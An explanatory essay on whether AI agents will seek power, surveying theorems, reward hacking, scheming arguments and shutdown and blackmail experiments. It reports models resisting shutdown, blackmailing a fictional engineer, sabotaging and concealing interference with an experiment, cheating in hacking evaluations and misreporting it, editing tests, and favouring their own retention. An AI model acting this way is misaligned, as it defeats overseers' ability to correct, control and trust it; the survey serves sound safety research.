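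Thornley's remedy is to remove an agent's preferences between longer and shorter lives. The agent would care about doing well in whatever time it has, but not about how much time that is. Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in small grid games. In a similar game, an agent has two moves to collect two coins, but can press a button to get three more moves. Thorstad says that an ordinary agent will often press the button to reach both coins, while an agent trained by the new method presses it about half the time and collects fewer coins on average. He calls this loss a "safety tax", and it could be large in jobs where it is useful to keep running. But the experiments count against the idea that a competent agent must resist shutdown, at least in very simple worlds.

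### What can be predicted without knowing an agent's goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what rational agents would do if their desires were random. He finds that they would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve their present desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds they may tend to keep their options open. These results support part of Bostrom's thesis, but Gallow doesn't think power-seeking belongs on the list of such tendencies. Disempowering people could even close off an agent's options, for example by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

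Whether AI agents would preserve their goals is also in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent that let its developers retrain it would not be making a mistake in reasoning, and one of the standard reasons to expect resistance would disappear.

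In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Nathaniel Sharadin examines what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. A natural answer is that the action makes success more likely, but that depends on what the action is compared with. Taking over a power station might make a robot more likely to deliver coffee than doing nothing would, but not more likely than walking to the kitchen would. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and accounts based on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that neither supports the dangerous kind of instrumental convergence. The comparison seems to matter because an agent chooses among all its available plans, so a plan to seize power has to be better than the best harmless one.

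In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the thesis. He considers agents that maximise expected utility. His only assumptions about their values are that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one they want, that no set of preferences is ruled out in advance, and that the agents are not indifferent between all outcomes. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. He then asks when an agent with randomly generated goals would choose the position with more power.

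An agent is more likely than not to choose a position that lets it do everything another position allows and more. If the position expands the agent's abilities in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a living agent can generally do nothing, with much the same result as being dead, or do something else. Free information fits it too, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

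Gallow had warned that under some definitions of power, the claim that power is useful is true but uninteresting, because being able to achieve one's ends is obviously useful. Tarsney answers that his results also bear on what an agent would give up for power, since an agent that would be better off with more power may accept some risk of a bad outcome to get it.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict, for every choice, which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to prefer. His proof works for three or more outcomes. With ten, one option lets the agent rule out a single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of one favoured outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each.

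| Agent's goals | Expected utility of ruling out one outcome | Expected utility of favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one thing it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one thing it likes. We can't predict both choices by assuming that each agent picks whichever option gives it more power. To know which option an AI agent would prefer, we have to know something about its goals or the process that produced them.

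In a world like the present one, an AI agent might have to choose between obeying its operators, which keeps its access to their computers, and escaping, which frees it from their orders but leaves it with fewer resources. Each option gives it some abilities and takes away others, so the usefulness of power may not predict which it will choose.

### When almost complete power is within reach

Tarsney finds that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It includes every lesser ability, so it involves no trade-off between different kinds of power. It would let an easily pleased agent avoid the one outcome it dislikes, or a hard-to-please agent guarantee the one it wants. No agent is likely ever to have absolute power, but Tarsney shows that coming very close would be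 almost as attractive.

Even then, an agent might not seek power. Suppose it expects to achieve 60% of what it wants by cooperating, all of it if it gains near-absolute power, and nothing if it tries to take power and fails. If it cares only about its own goals, it should try when its chance of success is above 60%. If cooperating would already achieve 95%, the chance has to be above 95%. Tarsney gives both reasons for restraint: the agent may have good prospects without more power, and it could lose a lot by seeking it.

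Given his result, the dispute depends partly on what the world will be like. If many AI systems, companies and governments check one another, no agent can expect to control everything, and it could lose a great deal by trying. The usefulness of power would then be weak evidence that an agent would try to seize it. If one system gets far ahead of everything that could stop it, near-absolute power becomes a realistic option, and only the system's own values would give it reason to hold back. This gives some support to those who want to limit the power people hand over to AI systems, but only as long as the limits keep working.

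An agent could have near-absolute power without disempowering people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who would each give way if anyone asked for something else. Each of them can therefore get any order they like. But when people want different things and refuse to give way, one person can get an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. An agent that wants an outcome people would reject therefore has a reason to weaken them, while an agent that shares their aims may have no such reason.

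### Does anyone have a reason to build such an agent?

Crawford (2023), who writes about technological progress, thinks Turner's theorem adds little to the intuition that having options is better. He grants that the coffee robot has to survive to make its delivery, but denies that every plan to fetch coffee has to include self-protection, let alone taking over the world. He thinks a harmless goal would lead to dangerous power-seeking only if the system optimised to an extreme degree.

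One of Crawford's examples comes from Arbital, a website about AI alignment, which describes a machine whose only goal is to keep a button pressed. To raise its chance of success slightly, the machine builds fortresses around the button and uses the energy of whole stars. Crawford says that nobody has an economic reason to build such a machine, because the return on the effort would be terrible. If a task is worth $1 million, raising the chance of success from 99.999% to 99.9999% is worth $9, so a system that took costs into account would stop long before it built a fortress.

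This is a good objection to the fortress example and to Bostrom's example of an AI that endlessly counts paperclips, but it works less well where power is easy to get. A trading agent that understood return on investment perfectly might still break into a rival's computers if that cost almost nothing and would earn millions. Weighing expense against gain leads an agent to avoid waste, but not to avoid harming others unless it includes their losses in the calculation.

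Crawford also disputes Carlsmith's interpretation of an OpenAI experiment in which teams of simulated agents played tens of millions of games of hide-and-seek and earned rewards only for hiding or finding. The hiders eventually learned to lock every box and ramp in place before the seekers could use them, which Carlsmith took as an example of AI systems discovering the value of resources. Crawford points out that the hiders ignored the ramps until the seekers had learned to climb over walls with them. The hiders took control of objects when their opponents' behavior made that useful, and showed no general tendency to collect things. He concedes that a more intelligent agent might think many steps ahead, so the experiment isn't strong evidence against power-seeking either.

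### What a sufficient argument would have to show

Defenders of the classic argument can answer that Thorstad sets the standard too high. His claim of "catastrophic goal pursuit" requires that a wide range of agents be likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity, but a single capable agent might be enough for a catastrophe. If developers released 1,000 agents, each able to take over and each with an independent 0.1% chance of wanting to, there would be a 63% chance that at least one wanted to. The chance of a catastrophe could be much lower, because copies of one model are not independent, and well-behaved agents might stop the others. But the defenders are right that a catastrophe doesn't require most agents to be dangerous.

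Defenders of the convergence thesis can also say that it was only meant to describe a default. In Tarsney's reconstruction, the argument also relies on the orthogonality thesis and on the claim that developers will find it hard to confirm before release that training has removed a dangerous tendency. Together, the three premises suggest that nobody should be extremely confident that a very capable agent won't seek power. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. He doesn't claim that the chance is that high, and he is unsure how hard alignment will be.

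This answer justifies caution, and it is a good reason to test agents carefully before giving them more access. It doesn't justify a high estimate of the danger. An argument for a high estimate would have to show several things about the agents that developers are actually going to build:

- Their goals, taken together and with the weights they give them, leave human control with too little weight to restrain them.
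- They will face situations in which seizing power serves those goals better than any harmless plan, after allowing for the chance of failure and its costs.
- What they want conflicts with what people want, so that gaining power means taking it from people.
- They would seek enough power to make the loss permanent, and could get it despite other AI systems and human institutions.
- Training and testing would fail to remove or reveal these tendencies in time.

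The theorems help mainly with the second condition. They describe situations in which power would serve many possible goals, and Tarsney's work suggests that these situations matter more as an agent gets closer to being able to control everything. None of the theorems can establish the first condition, because they either treat goals as random or take the agent's preferences as given. Evidence for that condition has to come from how developers train their models and how those models behave.

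## Where would goals opposed to the operators come from?

Training can give a model a goal that its operators would reject if the score rewards the wrong thing. This can also happen when the score rewards the right thing, if the model learns something else that scores equally well on the training cases.

### A wrong score and a wrong lesson

A wrong score leads to reward hacking. An early example, which Thorstad retells, is a simulated gardener from 2017 that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see. It stopped watering and learned to put a bucket over its head, because it lost no points for plants it couldn't see.

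Researchers call the other failure goal misgeneralisation. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to pursue the keys as well as the chests. This did no harm in training, because an agent needs keys to open chests. In levels with plenty of keys, however, it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

These failures need different remedies. More practice would only have made the gardener quicker with the bucket, so its designers had to change the score. The key collector's score was already correct, but it needed training on more varied levels, including some where extra keys were useless. Its failure was also harder to foresee because its behaviour in training looked fine, whereas anyone watching the gardener could see it using the bucket.

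A coding agent could go wrong in two ways. If it is scored on how many tests its program passes, it can get a perfect score by editing the tests. Even if the developers fix this, the agent may still learn to finish every task no matter what, because no operator told it to stop partway through one during training.

None of this amounts to a wish to overpower people. Thorstad points out that a system would count as misaligned if it cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To accept a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to people's loss of power, or value something else so highly that it outweighed that loss. The key collector shows that training can produce the wrong goal, but it is poor evidence that training will produce one this extreme.

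### Cheating in the models of 2026

Reward hacking has persisted as models have improved. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for it in hacking tests, where a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters. The rules specify which methods and machines are off limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) used an automated monitor to check what the models wrote and did, and to flag every attempt to go beyond the rules. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

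The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to cheat in some runs, with a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Some searched the internet for solutions, some attacked machines that were not the target, and some probed the testing software to see whether it leaked the answer. The true rates may be higher, because the monitor can miss cases.

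When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often said that the rules allowed it. Some of them may have misunderstood the rules, but a misunderstanding doesn't explain the runs in which a model considered in its chain of thought whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

The methods varied widely between models, and some models tried several in a single run. One especially persistent attempt came in a test that AISI had set up wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

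AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. This counts against the idea that a more capable model must become less obedient. But even an agent that cheated on only 1% of its tasks would cheat 100 times in 10,000 tasks.

Training can also cause cheating, not just fail to remove it. OpenAI found that its training had reinforced rule-breaking in agents involved in the incidents of 2026.

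### When a narrow lesson spreads

Training on one kind of bad behaviour can change how a model behaves in general, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. It then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

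This resembles goal misgeneralisation on a larger scale, and it is what we would expect if models learn personas from text. The result is worrying because developers who check only the behaviour they trained may miss the change, but it is less worrying as a forecast of how models will turn out, since developers rarely train a model on sabotage deliberately.

However, they do sometimes reward cheating by accident. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested whether this could have a similar effect. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

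In another version, the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but it mostly did not develop the wider misbehaviour. As in the insecure-code experiment, the wider misbehaviour seems to depend on whether the training implies that the model is doing something wrong.

### Counting the goals that training might produce

These experiments show what can happen under particular conditions. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith tries to assess what to expect from training in general. He considers whether a model might do well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He estimated the chance at roughly 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed models that are sophisticated enough to scheme.

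One of Carlsmith's main reasons for taking scheming seriously is a counting argument. An honest model needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high score, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. For example, a model that wants to calculate digits of pi, and understands that it is in training, can see that pleasing its developers will get it through. More goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument, which doesn't conclude that scheming is nearly certain. A model could end up scheming in many ways, so he thinks the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

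Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. They cite a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 examples. There are 100 million possible addition problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of ways to assign answers to problems has more than 430 million digits. Almost all the assignments that fit the 992 examples are wrong nearly everywhere else. Going by that count, one would expect the network to memorise the examples and fail on new problems, but it learned to add.

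Networks can also reach the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that classified their training examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. These networks lay close to the one that ordinary training found, which classified 98.5% of new examples correctly. Belrose and Pope conclude that training strongly favours some solutions over others, and that the number of solutions of each kind is little help in predicting which kind it will find. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

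Their argument shows that we can't conclude scheming is probable just because most goals that fit the training are scheming goals, but it doesn't settle how likely scheming is. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 scheming goals fit the training for every honest one. If training favours each honest goal over each scheming goal by a factor of 10,000, honesty is ten times as likely as scheming. If the factor is only 100, scheming is ten times as likely as honesty. To estimate the danger, we have to know how strongly training favours honest goals, which we can't learn by counting goals.

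The comparison with addition also has a weakness. A test on new sums would expose a network that had only memorised its examples, because it would get them wrong. But as defenders of the counting argument pointed out in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, a schemer would answer new questions correctly for as long as it thought this served its plan. Evidence that networks handle new cases well therefore doesn't distinguish an honest model from a patient schemer.

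In one small experiment, an agent in a video game learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to collect it. It could have learned a bizarre rule that also fitted those levels, but it learned the intended one. The remedy worked because the wrong goal led to a lower score in the altered levels. It would not work on a schemer that understood its training, because the schemer would collect the coin in those levels whatever its goal was.

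*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) adds that the count depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Its example is a puzzle about how likely it is that a random line across a circle is longer, inside the circle, than a side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits there. The probability is one third if you draw the line through two random points on the edge, one half if you pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and one quarter if you pick its midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to choose the line, and the same is true of a "random" goal.

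One commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare however one divided the possibilities. The reply was that most possible DNA sequences for a creature as clever as a mouse might produce one without legs, yet evolution readily produced legs. This analogy is a good reason not to infer a high probability of disaster from counting possible goals. But it doesn't show that training selects for safety as reliably as evolution selected for legs, so Belrose and Pope's 0.1% also looks too confident.

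### Understanding what people want

Thorstad thinks the old examples of misalignment are misleading because the systems in them understood so little. The key collector did not understand what a chest was for, whereas any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He tested this on a scenario of Russell's, in which a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and had this goal. It suggested sensible research, and when he asked about giving people tumours, it refused and explained why.

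This is good evidence that such a model would not misread the order. But a model can understand a value without acting on it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) prints the reasoning of a model in a fictional test where it could avoid being switched off by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. The model understood the objection, writing that this "could be considered blackmail", but gave it too little weight, calling the matter an ethical grey area and arguing that its assigned goal came first.

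Thorstad's test also took place in a chat, where models behave best because of how they are trained. Nearly all the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, for example, consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues found that this was enough for chatbots but not for agents. A model that refuses to describe a harmful act may therefore still carry one out when it has access to email and a task to finish.

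Understanding still helps, because developers can build on it. They could not have reasoned with the key collector about chests, but a language model already has a detailed picture of honesty and fairness, so training only has to make the model act on that picture. The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* show that this is possible to a considerable extent.

### What changed when Anthropic taught reasons

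Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude from responding to fictional tests by blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a very similar temptation and resisted it, but this barely helped. They then rewrote the examples so that the assistant also reasoned about its values, and finally tried a much smaller set in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice.

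| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour, averaged over three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| The assistant resists a similar temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| It resists and reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| It advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

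The advice worked as well as a body of text about temptations 28 times its size, although the advice looked much less like the tests. Its quality mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, this lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. If a survival drive followed from intelligence, this training should not have reduced blackmail so much.

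The results also show that a good test score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on temptations like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The training improved Sonnet's performance on that kind of test much more than it improved its general conduct.

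Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training adopted different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on beforehand. This is another sign that examples of good behaviour do little by themselves to determine a model's values. The same examples fitted both sets of values, much as the same levels had fitted both a goal of collecting keys and a goal of opening chests.

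Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating. The methods are meant for cases where a model draws the wrong lesson from its training, and tasks that reward cheating need better scoring instead. They also can't rule out that Claude would do serious harm in situations they haven't tested. They say that aligning superintelligent systems is an unsolved problem, and that they don't yet know whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable.

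### Does greater capability make failures more systematic?

A model can fail because it keeps pursuing the wrong thing, or because it behaves erratically. The classic fear is about the first kind of failure. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind becomes more common as models reason for longer and grow larger. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

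Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much its behaviour changes from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way, and 1 if its failures are entirely inconsistent.

Suppose two coding agents each fail an average of 10% of 100 software tests. One always fails the same ten, so its incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is 0. This agent seems to have learned something wrong. The other is unreliable and fails each test in one attempt out of ten. For each test, its error is 0.10, its squared bias is 0.10² = 0.01, and its variance is 0.09, so its incoherence is 0.09/0.10 = 0.9.

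Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was partly because harder tasks take longer. But even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent in this sense, although about equally accurate.

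Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more systematic on easy questions, but equally incoherent or slightly more so on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks' ability to identify the target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

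Averaging several answers made o4-mini more consistent, with variance inversely proportional to the number of answers. An agent usually can't do this with actions such as sending an email, because each attempt has real effects. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM objected that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary sense of the word. A superhuman system that almost never erred could still count as highly incoherent if its few errors varied. The arithmetic supports this objection. An agent that skilfully sabotaged its operators in one run out of 100 would have an incoherence of 0.99, because it behaved well in the other 99.

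In replies to RobertM's post, members of the team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. In their revised summary, they describe the relationship between their measure and model intelligence as inconsistent. They still defended the measure, arguing that a model whose failures vary is less likely to pursue the same bad goal across many copies and over a long time. That is a fair point about a takeover that takes months of coordinated work, but not about a single destructive act.

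*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the finding about length. A short argument may justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one could justify any of them. If so, the answers from longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model was answering.

A more important limit, which Hägele and colleagues point out themselves, is that their tasks had well-chosen targets. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more accurately, and the error that remains will be systematic. The gardener with the bucket, for example, was perfectly consistent. Hägele and colleagues therefore think their results make reward hacking relatively more important to study.

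So greater capability seems to change the form of misalignment more than it reliably raises or lowers the amount. Better models misread fewer instructions, and AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats. But AISI warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that do more damage and are harder to detect. If a new model cheated half as often as the old one but each case did ten times the harm, the total harm would be five times as great.

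### When would cheating become a lasting goal?

A model that cheats on a test has, at most, the goal of passing that test. Carlsmith distinguishes such a model from a schemer by how far ahead its goal extends. He uses "episode" for the period over which training rewards the consequences of a model's actions. A reward-seeker's goal is a high score within the episode, and it cheats if cheating raises the score, whereas a schemer pursues the score as a means to a goal that lies after the episode.

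Scheming therefore requires more than cheating does. The model has to understand that it is in training and what the training rewards. It needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, and it has to believe that scoring well now will give it, or other AIs, more power to achieve that goal later. Carlsmith expects advanced models that work on the open internet to meet the first requirement by default, but he thinks the others are much less certain.

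Training works against long-term goals whenever they lower a model's present score. It may also keep changing the goal of a model that performs well in order to protect that goal, in which case the strategy would fail. But companies want agents that can work towards distant results, such as making money over the next year. Carlsmith thinks training for such tasks makes goals that extend beyond the training episode more likely.

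Reward-seeking and a lasting goal can look identical while a high score serves both. Researchers would have to create situations in which they lead to different behaviour:

| Situation | A model that only seeks a high score | A model with a lasting goal |
|---|---|---|
| It can accept a lower score now for more influence later | Takes the higher score | Gives up some of the score |
| It moves to an unrelated task | Looks for whatever shortcut suits the new task | Works towards the same outcome as before |
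| It learns that developers will retrain it after the task | Has no reason to interfere | Has a reason to protect its goal |
| Cheating no longer raises the score | Has no reason to cheat, though a habit may persist | Still cheats where this serves its goal |

One test in which a model seems to pursue a goal opposed to its operators would not be enough to show that it has that goal, because it may just be playing a character that suits the scene. The same goal would have to appear in many settings, including some that don't resemble a story about AI, and the model would have to make sacrifices for it.

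To show that cheating turns into a lasting goal, researchers would also need a comparison. They could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, let cheating succeed for only one, and then put both in the situations above. It would be strong evidence if only the copy that had learned to cheat pursued a stable goal at the expense of its score, and did so more strongly the longer it had trained.

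The experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues comes closest to showing such a goal. It showed that learning to cheat can lead to sabotage on other tasks, which is more than a habit of taking shortcuts. But the misbehaviour took several forms, and sabotage in 12% of runs doesn't establish that a single goal caused them. Giving the model permission to cheat also prevented most of the misbehaviour, so cheating alone was not enough to produce it. AISI's cheating rates can't settle the matter either, because they measure how often models broke rules, not what a model would give up to reach the same goal later.

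## What shutdown and blackmail experiments show about self-preservation

An agent could have at least three reasons to try to keep running after its operators tell it to stop. Survival may be one of its final goals. It may need to keep running only to finish its task, which would make survival an instrumental goal. Or it may be playing the part that the scenario suggests, like a model that continues a story about a machine afraid of death.

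The behaviour can look the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to change the test and see whether the behaviour changes.

| Change to the test | If it wants to survive | If it wants to finish the task | If it is playing a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is already finished | Still resists | Complies | Depends on the story |
| Shutdown becomes permanent deletion | Resists more | No change | May resist more, because the story is more dramatic |
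| Operators say that stopping matters more than the task | Still resists | Complies, if it follows instructions | Complies, unless the order looks like part of a puzzle |
| The agent gets a different name or role | No change | No change | May change a great deal |

A model can have several of these motives at once, so a test may reveal only the strongest.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

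The best-known shutdown test comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. In Thorstad's account, Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, each model saw a warning that the next use of the command would run a script to switch it off. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems, for instance by tampering with the script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

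These high rates are weak evidence about motive, because the models had instructions to finish the problems and none to allow the shutdown. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt added that it should allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task, but in only 2% when the prompt gave this priority over any other instruction. Such a large drop is easier to explain if Grok 4 was giving the maths too much weight than if it wanted to survive.

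Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, re-ran the test in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives the results, with 1,000 runs for each version:

| Version of the test | Gemini allowed the shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| The prompt mentions only the maths | 7% |
| The prompt says a shutdown may come and to allow it | 84% |
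| The prompt says shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| The shutdown comes after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting it as a failure if a model looked through some files before complying. In the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs. In a smaller replication published by the training organisation BlueDot, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none with Google DeepMind's.

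The model showed no sign of a strong wish to survive, either when it faced deletion or when it had no work left to protect, so determination to finish the task is the better explanation. The results can't rule out a weak wish, though. Even with no resistance in 1,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, and a clear order could override a mild preference every time. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Schlatter and colleagues found sabotage rose modestly when models were told they would never run again, but only in models that already sabotaged the shutdown.

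Schlatter and colleagues largely agree with their critics that the models resisted shutdown because they had unfinished work. They differ over how easily instructions can remove the resistance, since some remained under Palisade's clarified prompts. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried those prompts and confirmed that they worked less well than the ones Rajamanoharan and Nanda had written. But their re-run did not include Grok 4, which had resisted most persistently.

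Some of the resistance may also have come from treating the test as a game. In 33% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply at once, its output questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Fewer failures occurred after an advance warning, but 89% of those raised the same question. In a discussion of the re-run, one reader compared the model to someone taking a maths quiz who hides their pen despite instructions to hand it over if asked. One of the researchers thought an escape room was a better comparison. A player who finds a key and hears that taking it will end the game early might well assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle.

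### The blackmail test

In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 pm. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The wider study covered 16 models. According to Anthropic's summary, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaks when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

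Zhang and colleagues also tested the two motives separately. They found that the threat of replacement was enough to produce harmful actions, even when the model's goal didn't conflict with the company's plans. A goal conflict alone was also enough to make models leak confidential documents. Determination to reach an assigned goal doesn't easily explain the first result, and a wish to survive doesn't explain the second. Role play could explain both, because a secret affair and a five o'clock deadline suggest a blackmail plot, whichever motive the model is given.

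Kutasov and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about Claude 4. They thought it more likely that its safety training had left a gap than that its training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. In their view, Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs in its earlier training data tend to do. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A wish to survive or determination to finish a task would not explain this difference. However, Sonnet 4 still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so the name explains only part of the behaviour.

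In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that it believed the situation was real, compared with 6.5% where it wrote that it was in a test. This seems to count against role play, because one might expect the opposite if the model were knowingly acting out a fiction. But a model can play a part without recognising the scene as fiction, and the character it plays would believe the events are real. The researchers also didn't assign these beliefs at random, so something else about a run could have led to both the statement and the blackmail.

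Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on this blackmail test, as heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reported. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar temptations, so their scores are weak evidence of better conduct elsewhere. Their successors' scores are stronger evidence because those models had no such training, although their training data may have included descriptions of the test.

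Models still fail in new ways when tested in new scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional project to remove a model's ability to report on its own states. The agent running the experiments had objected, but the project leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid its interference in 11 of them. In one run it replaced the data the experiment needed with zeros, so the training appeared to succeed but changed nothing.

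Nobody had threatened to switch the agent off, and the sabotage ruined the task. In another experiment, Claude Mythos Preview had to judge whether a model had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was always no, because the model had refused on ethical grounds. When told that this answer would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude gave the wrong answer 85.6% of the time. When told the reverse, that the wrong answer would discourage refusals, it gave that answer 16.7% of the time. Claude seems to have been protecting values it approved of, which is closer to the goal preservation that Bostrom predicted than to fear of shutdown.

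Lynch and colleagues warn against using their rates to rank models. They searched for scenarios that would produce failures and tailored some to particular models, so a model's low rate may only mean that they didn't find a scenario that makes it fail.

### Tests that separate the agent from its task

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested models without giving them a task that a shutdown could interrupt. Each model compared the test scores of a company's current AI system and a proposed replacement, then recommended whether the company should switch. It did this twice with the same scores, first in the role of the current system and then as the replacement. The researchers counted how often the model recommended keeping the current system in the first role but switching in the second.

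Across 1,000 scenarios, this happened 3.5% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61.3% with GPT-5.2 and 77.7% with a fast version of Grok 4. Most of the 23 models exceeded 40%. When the models played the old system, they often invented costs of switching that they dismissed when they played the new one. A model acting as an outside judge of the same scores usually agreed with the proposed replacement, so most of the distortion came from playing the system under threat.

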